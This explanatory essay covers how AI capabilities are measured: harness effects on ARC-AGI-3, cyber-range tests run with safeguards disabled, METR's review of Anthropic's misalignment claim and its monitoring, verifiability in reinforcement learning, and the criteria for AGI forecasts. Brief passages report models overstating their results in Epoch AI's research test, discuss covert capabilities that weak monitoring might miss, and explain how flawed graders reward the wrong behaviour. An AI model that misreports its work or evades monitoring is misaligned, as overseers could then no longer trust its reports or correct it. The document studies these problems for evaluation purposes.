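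ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on games kept off the public internet, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second one, the "provider adapter". With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning.

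| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is at least 35 percentage points at every setting. Higher spending doesn't explain the gap, because at maximum effort the higher-scoring adapter runs cost about $17,300, compared with about $26,100 for the standard runs.

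The harness limited the score in the middle column. The score rises steadily from low effort upwards and then levels off in the low sixties, so someone who had seen only that column would reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the model was approaching its limit.

OpenAI had already found the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and runs them that way in its products, so the official harness tested GPT-5.6 Sol under unfamiliar conditions.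 OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with GPT-6 Astra showed the same effect.

Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are correct and useful for different purposes. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare models from different companies under identical, minimal conditions. It also thinks that a true artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness, deciding for itself what to write down. The 99.9% score is more informative for customers who will use the model in OpenAI's own products. It is also more informative for anyone making a rule-out claim, because people who might misuse a model won't restrict themselves to a minimal harness.

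OpenAI's launch announcement gives the 99.9% figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* fairly objects that the announcement leaves out the conditions, but the headline's contrast is misleading, since a model always runs in some harness and the 62.7% came from one too. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so 62.7% does not mean the model is worse than people.

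Outsiders can build better harnesses as well. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, report a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had previously scored 30.16%. They were promoting their own product, and a harness written for particular games can contain part of the solution. If this one does, that would be a good reason to distrust the score as a measure of the model's general intelligence. A dangerous capability that appeared only with a task-specific harness would still be a concern, because a malicious user can write such a harness too.

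### Gains after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of improving a model that has already been trained: tools, prompting, programs that organise the model's work, picking the best of several answers, and further training on generated data. Because each technique had its own benchmark, the paper compares them by their "compute-equivalent gain". If a prompting method raises a model's score as much as five times the training computation would, its gain is 5.

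Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some had more than 20. Those that required further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a gain of 5 was equivalent to about a year of that growth. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves. A technique that helps a great deal with arithmetic may do nothing for translation, and the gains from different techniques don't simply multiply.

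Developers have since trained their models to reason at length and use tools, so anyone who tests a current model already gets many of the gains that Davidson and colleagues counted. A suitable harness can still raise newer models' scores substantially. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled, as did GPT-5.5's on AppSci-Bench when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra's score rose more than fivefold. These are among the larger published differences, so they don't show what a typical model gains on a typical test, but a claim that rules out a capability has to hold even for gains this large.

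### What a good rule-out needs

Testers should try hard to make the system succeed, giving it suitable tools and a generous budget and switching off any safeguards that a determined user might get around. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reporting results only for a model with its safeguards on understates how dangerous it would be if someone defeated them. Their reporting standard asks developers to describe how they elicited the model's performance, which results would rule a capability in or out, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong.

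The test should also be easier than the capability people fear. If a model can't spot the mistakes in ordinary laboratory instructions, it probably can't guide an amateur through a much harder procedure. This argument assumes that the harder task requires the easier one, and the tasks that are difficult for AI systems aren't always the ones that are difficult for people.

The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, with challenges in four grades of difficulty. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Its success rate rose slightly across these grades, so it would have been wrong to conclude from its failures on easy challenges that it couldn't solve hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, so it also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.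 Neither model solved any challenges in the top grade, "Elite".

Because elicitation and models both improve, a rule-out needs a margin and an expiry date. Suppose the best system can complete tasks that take people 40 hours, and the feared capability requires tasks of 320 hours. The margin M is 320/40, or 8. Let g be the factor by which better elicitation might lengthen the system's horizon, and T the time in which the horizons of new systems double. The rule-out then lasts for

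t = T × log₂(M/g).

If g is 2, two doublings remain, so the claim holds for about seven months at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or nearly 14 months at the 207 days in METR's 2025 paper. The calculation assumes that the trend continues and uses the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. If even an occasional success would be dangerous, the real margin is smaller. An early warning threshold, like Anthropic's for automated research, serves the same purpose as the margin, because the company has to respond before the feared capability arrives.

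A test can rule out a capability only if the system fails the test. METR's hard software tasks therefore couldn't rule one out for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. METR also found that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, focused on the wrong measures of success. These mistakes are evidence that the model wasn't yet a dependable researcher, but they don't establish a limit on what it can do, because a better prompt or a second agent checking its work might correct them.

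Anthropic faced the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 it argued that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its tests were saturated, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported its claim. METR came to agree with the claim because of evidence that appeared later, and would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Employees who use a model every day may well be right about what it can't do. But 16 people at one company are a small group with a stake in the answer, and outsiders can't check their judgement as they could check a failed test.

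### The simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer networks by having them attack simulated ones. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately leave any way to break in.

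AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 independent runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate was at most 22%, so the difference between the models is very unlikely to be luck.

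The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error also gave the model a head start. The successes therefore don't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company whose staff would notice and respond.

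Those conditions make the failures more informative, because a model that can't break into a network that nobody is defending is unlikely to break into one that somebody is. GPT-5.6 Sol's results were therefore fairly good evidence that this model, as AISI ran it, couldn't break into a well-defended company alone, but they were a very poor guide to what OpenAI's next major model could do. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

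Counting only complete successes can make such a change look more sudden than it is. If a task has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each independently 90% of the time, it will complete the whole task in only 3% of attempts, compared with 52% if it succeeds at each step 98% of the time. In real attempts a model can often retry a failed step, but the same effect occurs. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI recorded how many each model completed. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but averaged 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times in ten. A forecaster who knew that Opus 4.6 was getting halfway would have had much more warning than one who knew only that it had never finished.

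Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, and it expanded the testing of its safeguards accordingly. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's response puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model lacks the capability, which is sensible when wrongly ruling it out would do far more harm than an unnecessary precaution.

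OpenAI has since rated both Astra models Critical, and AISI believes its result supports that rating. Because the result comes from one simulated network, it supports the second part of the definition better than the first, which concerns many real systems.

### METR and Anthropic's low-risk claim

Anthropic's August 2026 report argues that the models it had in July carried a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Part of the argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models get larger.

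In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, as METR's best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

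METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. One reason was the company's monitoring of its models. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This doubt greatly reduces what anyone can learn from a reassuring result. Suppose a reader starts out 80% confident that the risk is low, and Anthropic's methods would give a result of "low" 95% of the time if that were true. If they would also give that result 10% of the time when the risk was high, seeing it should raise the reader's confidence to 97%. If the figure were 70% instead of 10%, confidence should rise only to 84%. These invented numbers illustrate why METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion and still think poorly of the argument for it.

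Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR had for its November assessment of research speed. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change any conclusions, so readers can at least see all of the reasoning.

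METR's agreement also applies only to a specific date. An argument that rules out a risk because capabilities are limited weakens as capabilities grow, while one that relies on reliable safeguards might still hold for stronger models. The review appeared on 20 October, about three months after the date the claim refers to. If Anthropic's newest models had improved at the pace METR has measured for public ones, by then they could have completed tasks nearly twice as long.

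## Does AI improve faster where answers can be checked?

METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026, before its release. METR (2026) judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. This fits many researchers' expectation that AI will improve fastest at work where a computer can check each answer, such as mathematics and much of programming, and more slowly at work that depends on judgement. If they are right, forecasters could use this pattern to predict which capabilities will arrive first.

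"Verifiable" here describes the individual answers to a task, not claims about what a system can do, so "checkable" is a better word for tasks with such answers. Chess is checkable because anyone can see who won a game, even though nobody can verify that an engine plays perfectly. Leela Chess Zero became far stronger than any person by playing against itself and learning from the results.

### How checks train a model

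In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In a common version, the model writes several answers to one problem, and each answer's weight in training is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are right. The average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the right answers a little more likely and the wrong ones a little less likely. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

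The model doesn't need example solutions, but it needs a grade for every attempt, and a large training run involves a huge number of attempts. If a program takes one second to check each attempt, a thousand computers can grade a million in about 17 minutes. An expert who takes an hour per attempt would need 500 years of full-time work to grade the same million.

The grades also have to be accurate. Suppose the model is right half the time and the grader gives the wrong verdict on a random share e of attempts. Right answers then score only 1 − 2e higher than wrong ones on average, so the model needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many attempts to learn the same amount. That is 1.6 times as many if the grader errs 10% of the time and 25 times as many if it errs 40%.

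Random errors in checking answers slow learning, but systematic errors train the model toward the wrong behavior. If a program's tests never include an empty file, training will reward programs even if they crash on one. If human graders prefer confident prose, the model will learn to sound confident.

### From mechanism to forecast

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve but a moment to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. A scientist may think of a hypothesis in minutes and need years to test it.

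Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. By this "verifier's law", AI will eventually do everything that is both possible to solve and easy to check. A task is easy to check if people agree on what counts as a good answer, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and answers can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. People can make a task more checkable by preparing aids such as an answer key or tests for a program.

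Few tasks meet all of these conditions.

| Task | Agreed right answer? | Time per check | Errors in the check | Partial credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a formally stated theorem | Yes | Usually seconds or minutes | Almost none | No |
| Writing a program that comes with tests | Mostly | Seconds or minutes | Any fault the tests miss | Some |
| Inventing a better way to train a model | Yes, the measured gain | Often hours or days of computing | Some, as results vary between runs | Yes |
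| Rating a philosophical argument | Experts often disagree | Minutes of an expert's time | Many | Yes |
| Choosing a research direction | Experts often disagree | Years | Many | Yes, but very late |

Formal proofs don't meet the last condition, because a proof either passes or fails, with no partial credit. AI has still made some of its most striking progress in mathematics, so not all of the conditions are necessary. Trainers can make up for the lack of partial credit by starting with easier theorems or splitting a hard one into steps.

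The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed a similar rule in November 2025. He called verifiability the "most predictive feature" of whether AI training can automate a task (quoted in Willison, 2025). He considers a task verifiable to the extent that an AI can "practice" it, which means the model must be able to start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Ordinary software, by contrast, easily automates whatever a programmer can specify, according to Karpathy. The technology publisher O'Reilly calls the idea a huge step forward but warns that verification might prove harder than training the models.

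Easy checking isn't enough for AI to improve quickly at a task. Anyone can check a proposed factorisation of a 2,048-bit number, a size common in internet security, by multiplying the factors. But practically every guess is wrong, so a model has no successes to learn from. Wei's law allows for this by covering only solvable tasks. That restriction also makes the law hard to refute, because any checkable task that AI hasn't done might be impossible or just need more time.

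Karpathy's version is more useful to a forecaster because it predicts the order in which tasks will be automated, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. According to Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy thinks AI will eventually be able to automate everything and that verifiability mainly determines the order.

### What a proof checker checks

Mathematics has the best checks of any field. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems can write proofs in enough detail for a small core program to check that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the program accepts a proof, the theorem is true as written in Lean, regardless of how long the proof is or who produced it.

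People still have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and check that nobody has added an axiom just to make the proof easier. A theorem can be correct but apply to nothing. For example, "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true and easy to prove, because there are no even primes greater than 2. A similar mistake deep inside a long definition could produce a theorem that looks impressive but also applies to nothing.

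The quantum Yang–Mills proof shows how much work this reading can take. Yang and Mills wrote down a new type of physical theory in 1954, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts. Physicists use such a theory to describe the strong nuclear force, but nobody had proved that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in three dimensions of space and one of time. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated Lean proof that it is. The proof covers half of a Millennium Prize problem, which also requires proving a "mass gap", roughly that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

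A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the result. One member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem. The committee's second statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reported on 3 November that the committee was checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

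The committee had finished with this first submission by 25 November. Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. This was a little like proving that a four-legged animal exists when the claim was about horses. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

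The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean can't detect this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea. Credit can matter as much as correctness to a forecaster, since a milestone may require AI to solve a problem without human help. A proof that relies heavily on earlier human work is weaker evidence that AI has done so.

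This kind of human checking is already a bottleneck. OpenAI's claims also covered quantum chromodynamics (the full theory of the strong force) and completions of the Standard Model of particle physics, according to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*. The committee was criticized for withholding material during its review, and then released everything else it had received from OpenAI, marked as unassessed. Other people had also sent in work on Yang–Mills theory, and the committee couldn't promise to review it all.

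Badly worded theorems could become more dangerous if models write the statements as well as the proofs. Training that rewards a model for proving its own statements will favour statements that are easy to prove, whether or not they mean what people intended.

Human checkers can miss errors in a proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its human proof fills about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments along the way, though most were minor.

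The classification was a safer case than Yang–Mills in one respect, because mathematicians had long agreed on what the theorem should state. It is also evidence of a different ability, because the agents worked from a human proof. Their success shows that AI can turn an argument into checkable form and repair it on the way, but it doesn't show that AI could have found the classification.

### Work that needs a judge

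In METR's November 2026 tests, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that call for judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs.

Press accounts of the results differ. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. According to Faisal, no model met the required standard.

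"Borderline above the bar" and "not useful" may both be right, because an evaluation could be competent and still be no use to researchers who have better ideas of their own. But Newsroom America doesn't explain what the bar was, so the rating doesn't show whether models have reached a professional standard. The more cautious reading is that the evaluations they designed improved over the year, but METR's staff still wouldn't have used them.

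In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR used a dataset of this kind, LMCA, when it tested Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026). *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) describes LMCA as more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts score each argument, and a model does well if its scores are close to theirs.

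LMCA scores models against the experts' opinions, so a model that judged arguments better than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The test can therefore show that models are catching up with experts, but not reliably whether they have surpassed them.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models hadn't seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

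A simple version of the rule would have predicted a better result from the models, because a computer can check the answer by measuring how much a training method helps. But it has to train a model to do so, which makes each attempt slow and expensive. The task therefore fails Wei's condition that checking be quick and Karpathy's condition that many attempts be possible.

The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Epoch AI could detect this because it had the measurements. In a field without such measurements, a reader might easily have believed the write-ups.

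The 15% is measured against a human method that had worked, and researchers try many ideas that don't, so it isn't a share of human ability. Most researchers with the same budget would probably have fallen well short of that method too, but without a human baseline nobody knows by how much. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are poor evidence of whether they could have invented it.

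Kirgis and colleagues' study fits the rule more neatly. Agents managed all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. An agent gets quick feedback on engineering, since a program either runs or crashes, but not on whether a finding is sound and worth publishing.

The choice of judges is a weakness, as is the small number of questions. Authors who have spent months on a question may be hard on an answer that differs from their own. Kirgis and colleagues' result would be stronger evidence if the same authors had also judged attempts by researchers new to the question, without knowing which attempts came from AI. If they had rejected most of the researchers' attempts too, the agents' two failures would mean little.

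### Ability or measurement?

AI may score lower on judged work partly because judges notice faults that automatic checks miss. METR's *Research Update* (2025) graded the same work both ways. METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time.

METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed. None could be added to the project without further work. METR roughly estimated that even the four that had passed would have needed an average of 26 minutes of repairs, about a third of the average time people had originally taken to do the jobs. Zero out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%, but the gap between the two ways of grading is still large.

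A score on automatically graded programming tasks can therefore greatly exaggerate how much finished work an agent produces. This doesn't mean that AI is intrinsically bad at whatever the tests left out. Eleven of the 15 submissions had faults in formatting or in how they declared data types, which the tests didn't check for, although ordinary programming tools detect most such faults automatically. But someone has to read the work to find poor documentation or code that is hard to maintain.

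METR also used a basic harness and two mature projects with very high standards, so the agent might have done better with other tools or on less demanding projects. The model is nearly two years old, so its scores don't indicate what agents can do now.

More recent figures from OpenAI on its own research show that "programming" is too broad a category for the rule. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Programming is the standard example of a checkable field, yet the agents did worse at this kind of programming than at monitoring training. The coding tasks may have been harder or longer, however, and a comparison that doesn't account for difficulty can't isolate the effect of checkability.

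*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* investigated why agents are much stronger at some tasks than others. It found little or no support for any of its hypotheses, and attributes this mostly to its own methods and the data. METR's time-horizon tasks are poorly suited to testing for an effect of checkability, because they were mostly chosen to be easy to score.

### Behind, or slower?

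AI can be worse at work that can't be checked and still be improving at it just as quickly. Todd argues that people confuse lower ability with slower improvement, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check.

A skill that started improving late can be hard to distinguish from one that is improving slowly. Suppose AI went from useless at a checkable skill in 2022 to expert in 2026, at a steady pace. If an uncheckable skill improves at the same pace but started two years later, it will be halfway to expert level in 2026 and get there in 2028. If it started in 2022 but improves half as fast, it will also be halfway in 2026 but won't get there until 2030. Results from 2026 alone can't distinguish these cases. A measurement from 2025 would help, because the skill that started late would then have been a quarter of the way to expert level and the slower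 one three-eighths.

Todd therefore looks at trends. AI's scores on LMCA have risen steadily since 2023, and if they keep rising at that rate, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-written text to passages by famous authors more than half the time.

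These examples refute the claim that AI improves only at mathematics and coding. They are weaker evidence that it improves equally fast at everything. Todd doesn't claim that it does, and he allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The quiz tests whether readers like a passage, which doesn't show whether AI can sustain a good novel. The 2028 date comes from extending one line on a chart, but test scores often rise more slowly near the top.

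Trends in uncheckable work also have a selection problem, because people can only plot progress on tasks they have found a way to score, and those are likely to be the more checkable ones. TastEval, another of Todd's examples, measures "research taste" by asking models to design experiments for improving an AI model. A model with better taste reaches the same performance with less computation. This is a sensible measure of one part of taste, but it relies on giving that part a numerical score.

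*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that only time and real-world impact can show how much a research idea matters, because even peer review often can't. On this view, AI judges or simulated research won't provide a good enough reward for taste, the ability to judge which ideas will matter. If the argument is right, benchmarks could show fast progress while taste, the ability that matters most to research, improves slowly, and people would find out years later. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors at METR, also expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

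### Does skill carry over?

Karpathy expects progress on tasks whose answers can't be checked to depend on weaker methods, such as imitating people, or on skill carrying over from checkable tasks. Such carry-over is plausible, because a model that learns to plan a long proof, notice a mistake and go back may be able to do the same with a legal argument. Todd thinks AI does generalise in this way, and that checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer.

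Recent gains in law or philosophy don't prove that training on mathematics and coding improves AI in other fields. Developers also made their models larger, trained them on more text, and rewarded them for answers that people or other AI systems preferred. Any of these changes could have produced the gains instead.

Developers could train directly on uncheckable work by using AI systems as judges. METR pointed out in 2025 that if such judges give useful rewards for messy tasks, the gap between checkable and uncheckable work is less likely to be a lasting barrier. But the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index missed the crude 3D model behind an attractive picture. An AI system trained on that judge's scores might well learn to make better pictures and neglect the 3D models.

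Todd suggests that better learning algorithms could speed up progress by letting models learn from fewer attempts, which would help most where each check takes a lot of resources. He thinks the results of the search for such algorithms can probably be checked too, and that the search could succeed in as little as a year. Epoch AI tested models on similar work, and the two that hadn't seen the human method fell far short of it. Stronger models may do better, but a forecaster who expects a breakthrough within a year is assuming an ability that neither model showed in this test.

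### Experiments that could decide it

A developer could test whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks by taking two copies of the same model and giving one extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding alone. Experts would then judge both copies' legal advice, philosophical arguments and evaluation designs, unlabelled and mixed with work by people. If the extra training improved only mathematics and coding, carry-over would be weak, but if it improved everything, checkability would matter much less to a forecast.

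That experiment wouldn't show whether checkability caused the rapid progress in mathematics and coding, because developers may have put more effort into those fields. Karpathy, for example, attributes GPT-4's large improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess to what OpenAI chose to include in training. Dubach reports Karpathy saying that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing".

To separate the two explanations, researchers could pick a field that the large developers have neglected, build a good automatic check for it and train a model there. Karpathy predicts that such a model would do very well. For a fair comparison, the researchers would spend the same amount on a similar field without a check, for instance on collecting examples of expert work to imitate. If the model improved as much in the second field, the rule would mostly reflect where developers spend their money.

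Forecasting real events is an intermediate case, because the answers are objective but may take months to arrive. Even so, the best bots on Metaculus nearly caught up with professional forecasters within about a year. Developers can partly avoid the delay by training a model on old questions whose outcomes weren't in its earlier training data.

The same method is harder to use for judging research directions. Scientists now know fairly well which ideas from 2016 mattered, so a developer could reward a model for picking them out. But a current model has probably read how those ideas turned out, so it could choose the right ones without any taste. A developer could train a new model only on text from before 2017, but that model would have far less to learn from, and any one year produces few important ideas.

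## How is a forecast of human-level AI settled?

There is no automatic check for human-level AI, so people who want to bet on when it will arrive must first agree on what would count. They can write a list of tests or name someone to decide. Both methods can produce a clear answer, but usually to a narrower question than the one people were arguing about.

### Two questions on Metaculus

In two separate questions, Metaculus asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. Each question has four criteria.

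| Question | Criterion | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Probably within reach, but disputed |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on a Winograd test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Almost certainly within reach |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Almost certainly within reach |
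| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with less than 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine | No accepted demonstration |
| General | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions | No accepted demonstration |
| General | Average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject | Average reached, every subject doubtful |
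| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt | Probably within reach |

According to the criteria summarised in *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, a typical college-educated person could easily complete the four weaker tasks. A single system has to complete all four. Matuschak quotes the rule that the system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, so a bundle of specialised programs wouldn't count.

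On 26 October 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. For general AI, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second.

A quarter of the probability for weakly general AI was therefore on dates that had already passed. This can make sense because the question resolves to the date when the successful system was first publicly described, and a model already on sale might later prove to be that system. Some forecasters may also not have updated their answers.

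Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, judged that OpenAI's models had met three of the four weaker criteria. In his view, GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test criterion, GPT-3 the Winograd criterion and GPT-4 the SAT criterion, so only the Atari game criterion was still unmet.

This count is a little generous because it combines results from three models, while the question requires a single model to meet all the criteria. GPT-3 also scored only about 78% on WinoGrande, a harder set of Winograd questions. GPT-4.5's result came from five-minute conversations. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four criteria because it was the only adversarial one. Current models are much stronger than these three, so a single current model could probably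 meet all three criteria, but it would still have to play the game to meet the fourth.

### Why a question can stay open

Metaculus relies on others to run the tests and publish a result, but nobody has the job of doing so. The Loebner Prize contest stopped after 2019 without awarding the silver prize. A large AI company could probably find out within weeks whether its best model can explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, but it has little commercial reason to try.

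Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records an earlier Metaculus median of 18 October 2025 for weakly general AI. The median is now almost two years later, even though AI has improved faster than many forecasters expected. A large part of the reason is probably that the required Atari result is still missing. But the fact that the question is still unresolved doesn't show whether models can't play the game well enough or nobody has tried properly.

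The resolution date therefore depends both on when a system has the abilities and on when someone tests it and publishes the results. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that some system will have all four abilities by a certain date and, if one does, a 50% chance that someone will have run the tests and published the results by then. The chance that the question resolves by that date is then 40%, and a reader who takes this as the chance that the capability exists will think it half as likely as the forecaster does.

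The question about general AI could stay open for other reasons. A system that could do every office job might be unable to build the model car because no robot hand was good enough. A system might also fail the MMLU criterion because of errors in the answer key. Aryo Gema and colleagues found in 2024 that 57% of the MMLU virology questions they examined contained errors, so a system that knew virology perfectly could still score below 75%.

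### How a question can close too early

Metaculus's criteria allow for a resolution without any published test. A copy of the general AI question on Manifold lists three ways to resolve it:

1. Someone directly demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria.
2. The developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them.
3. A committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote.

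The second and third ways partly solve the problem of tests that nobody runs, but they rely on trust instead of verification. A company could resolve the question with a statement that people found credible, even if it had never built the model car.

A system that passes every required test might still not be what people meant by general AI. A developer could train an existing model specifically on Winograd questions, SAT problems and one Atari game. It would still be a single system, so the question could resolve, but the model might be no better at anything else. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the system that resolves the harder question will be general enough to be called AGI. At one point, traders in this small market put the chance that the criteria were too weak at 76%.

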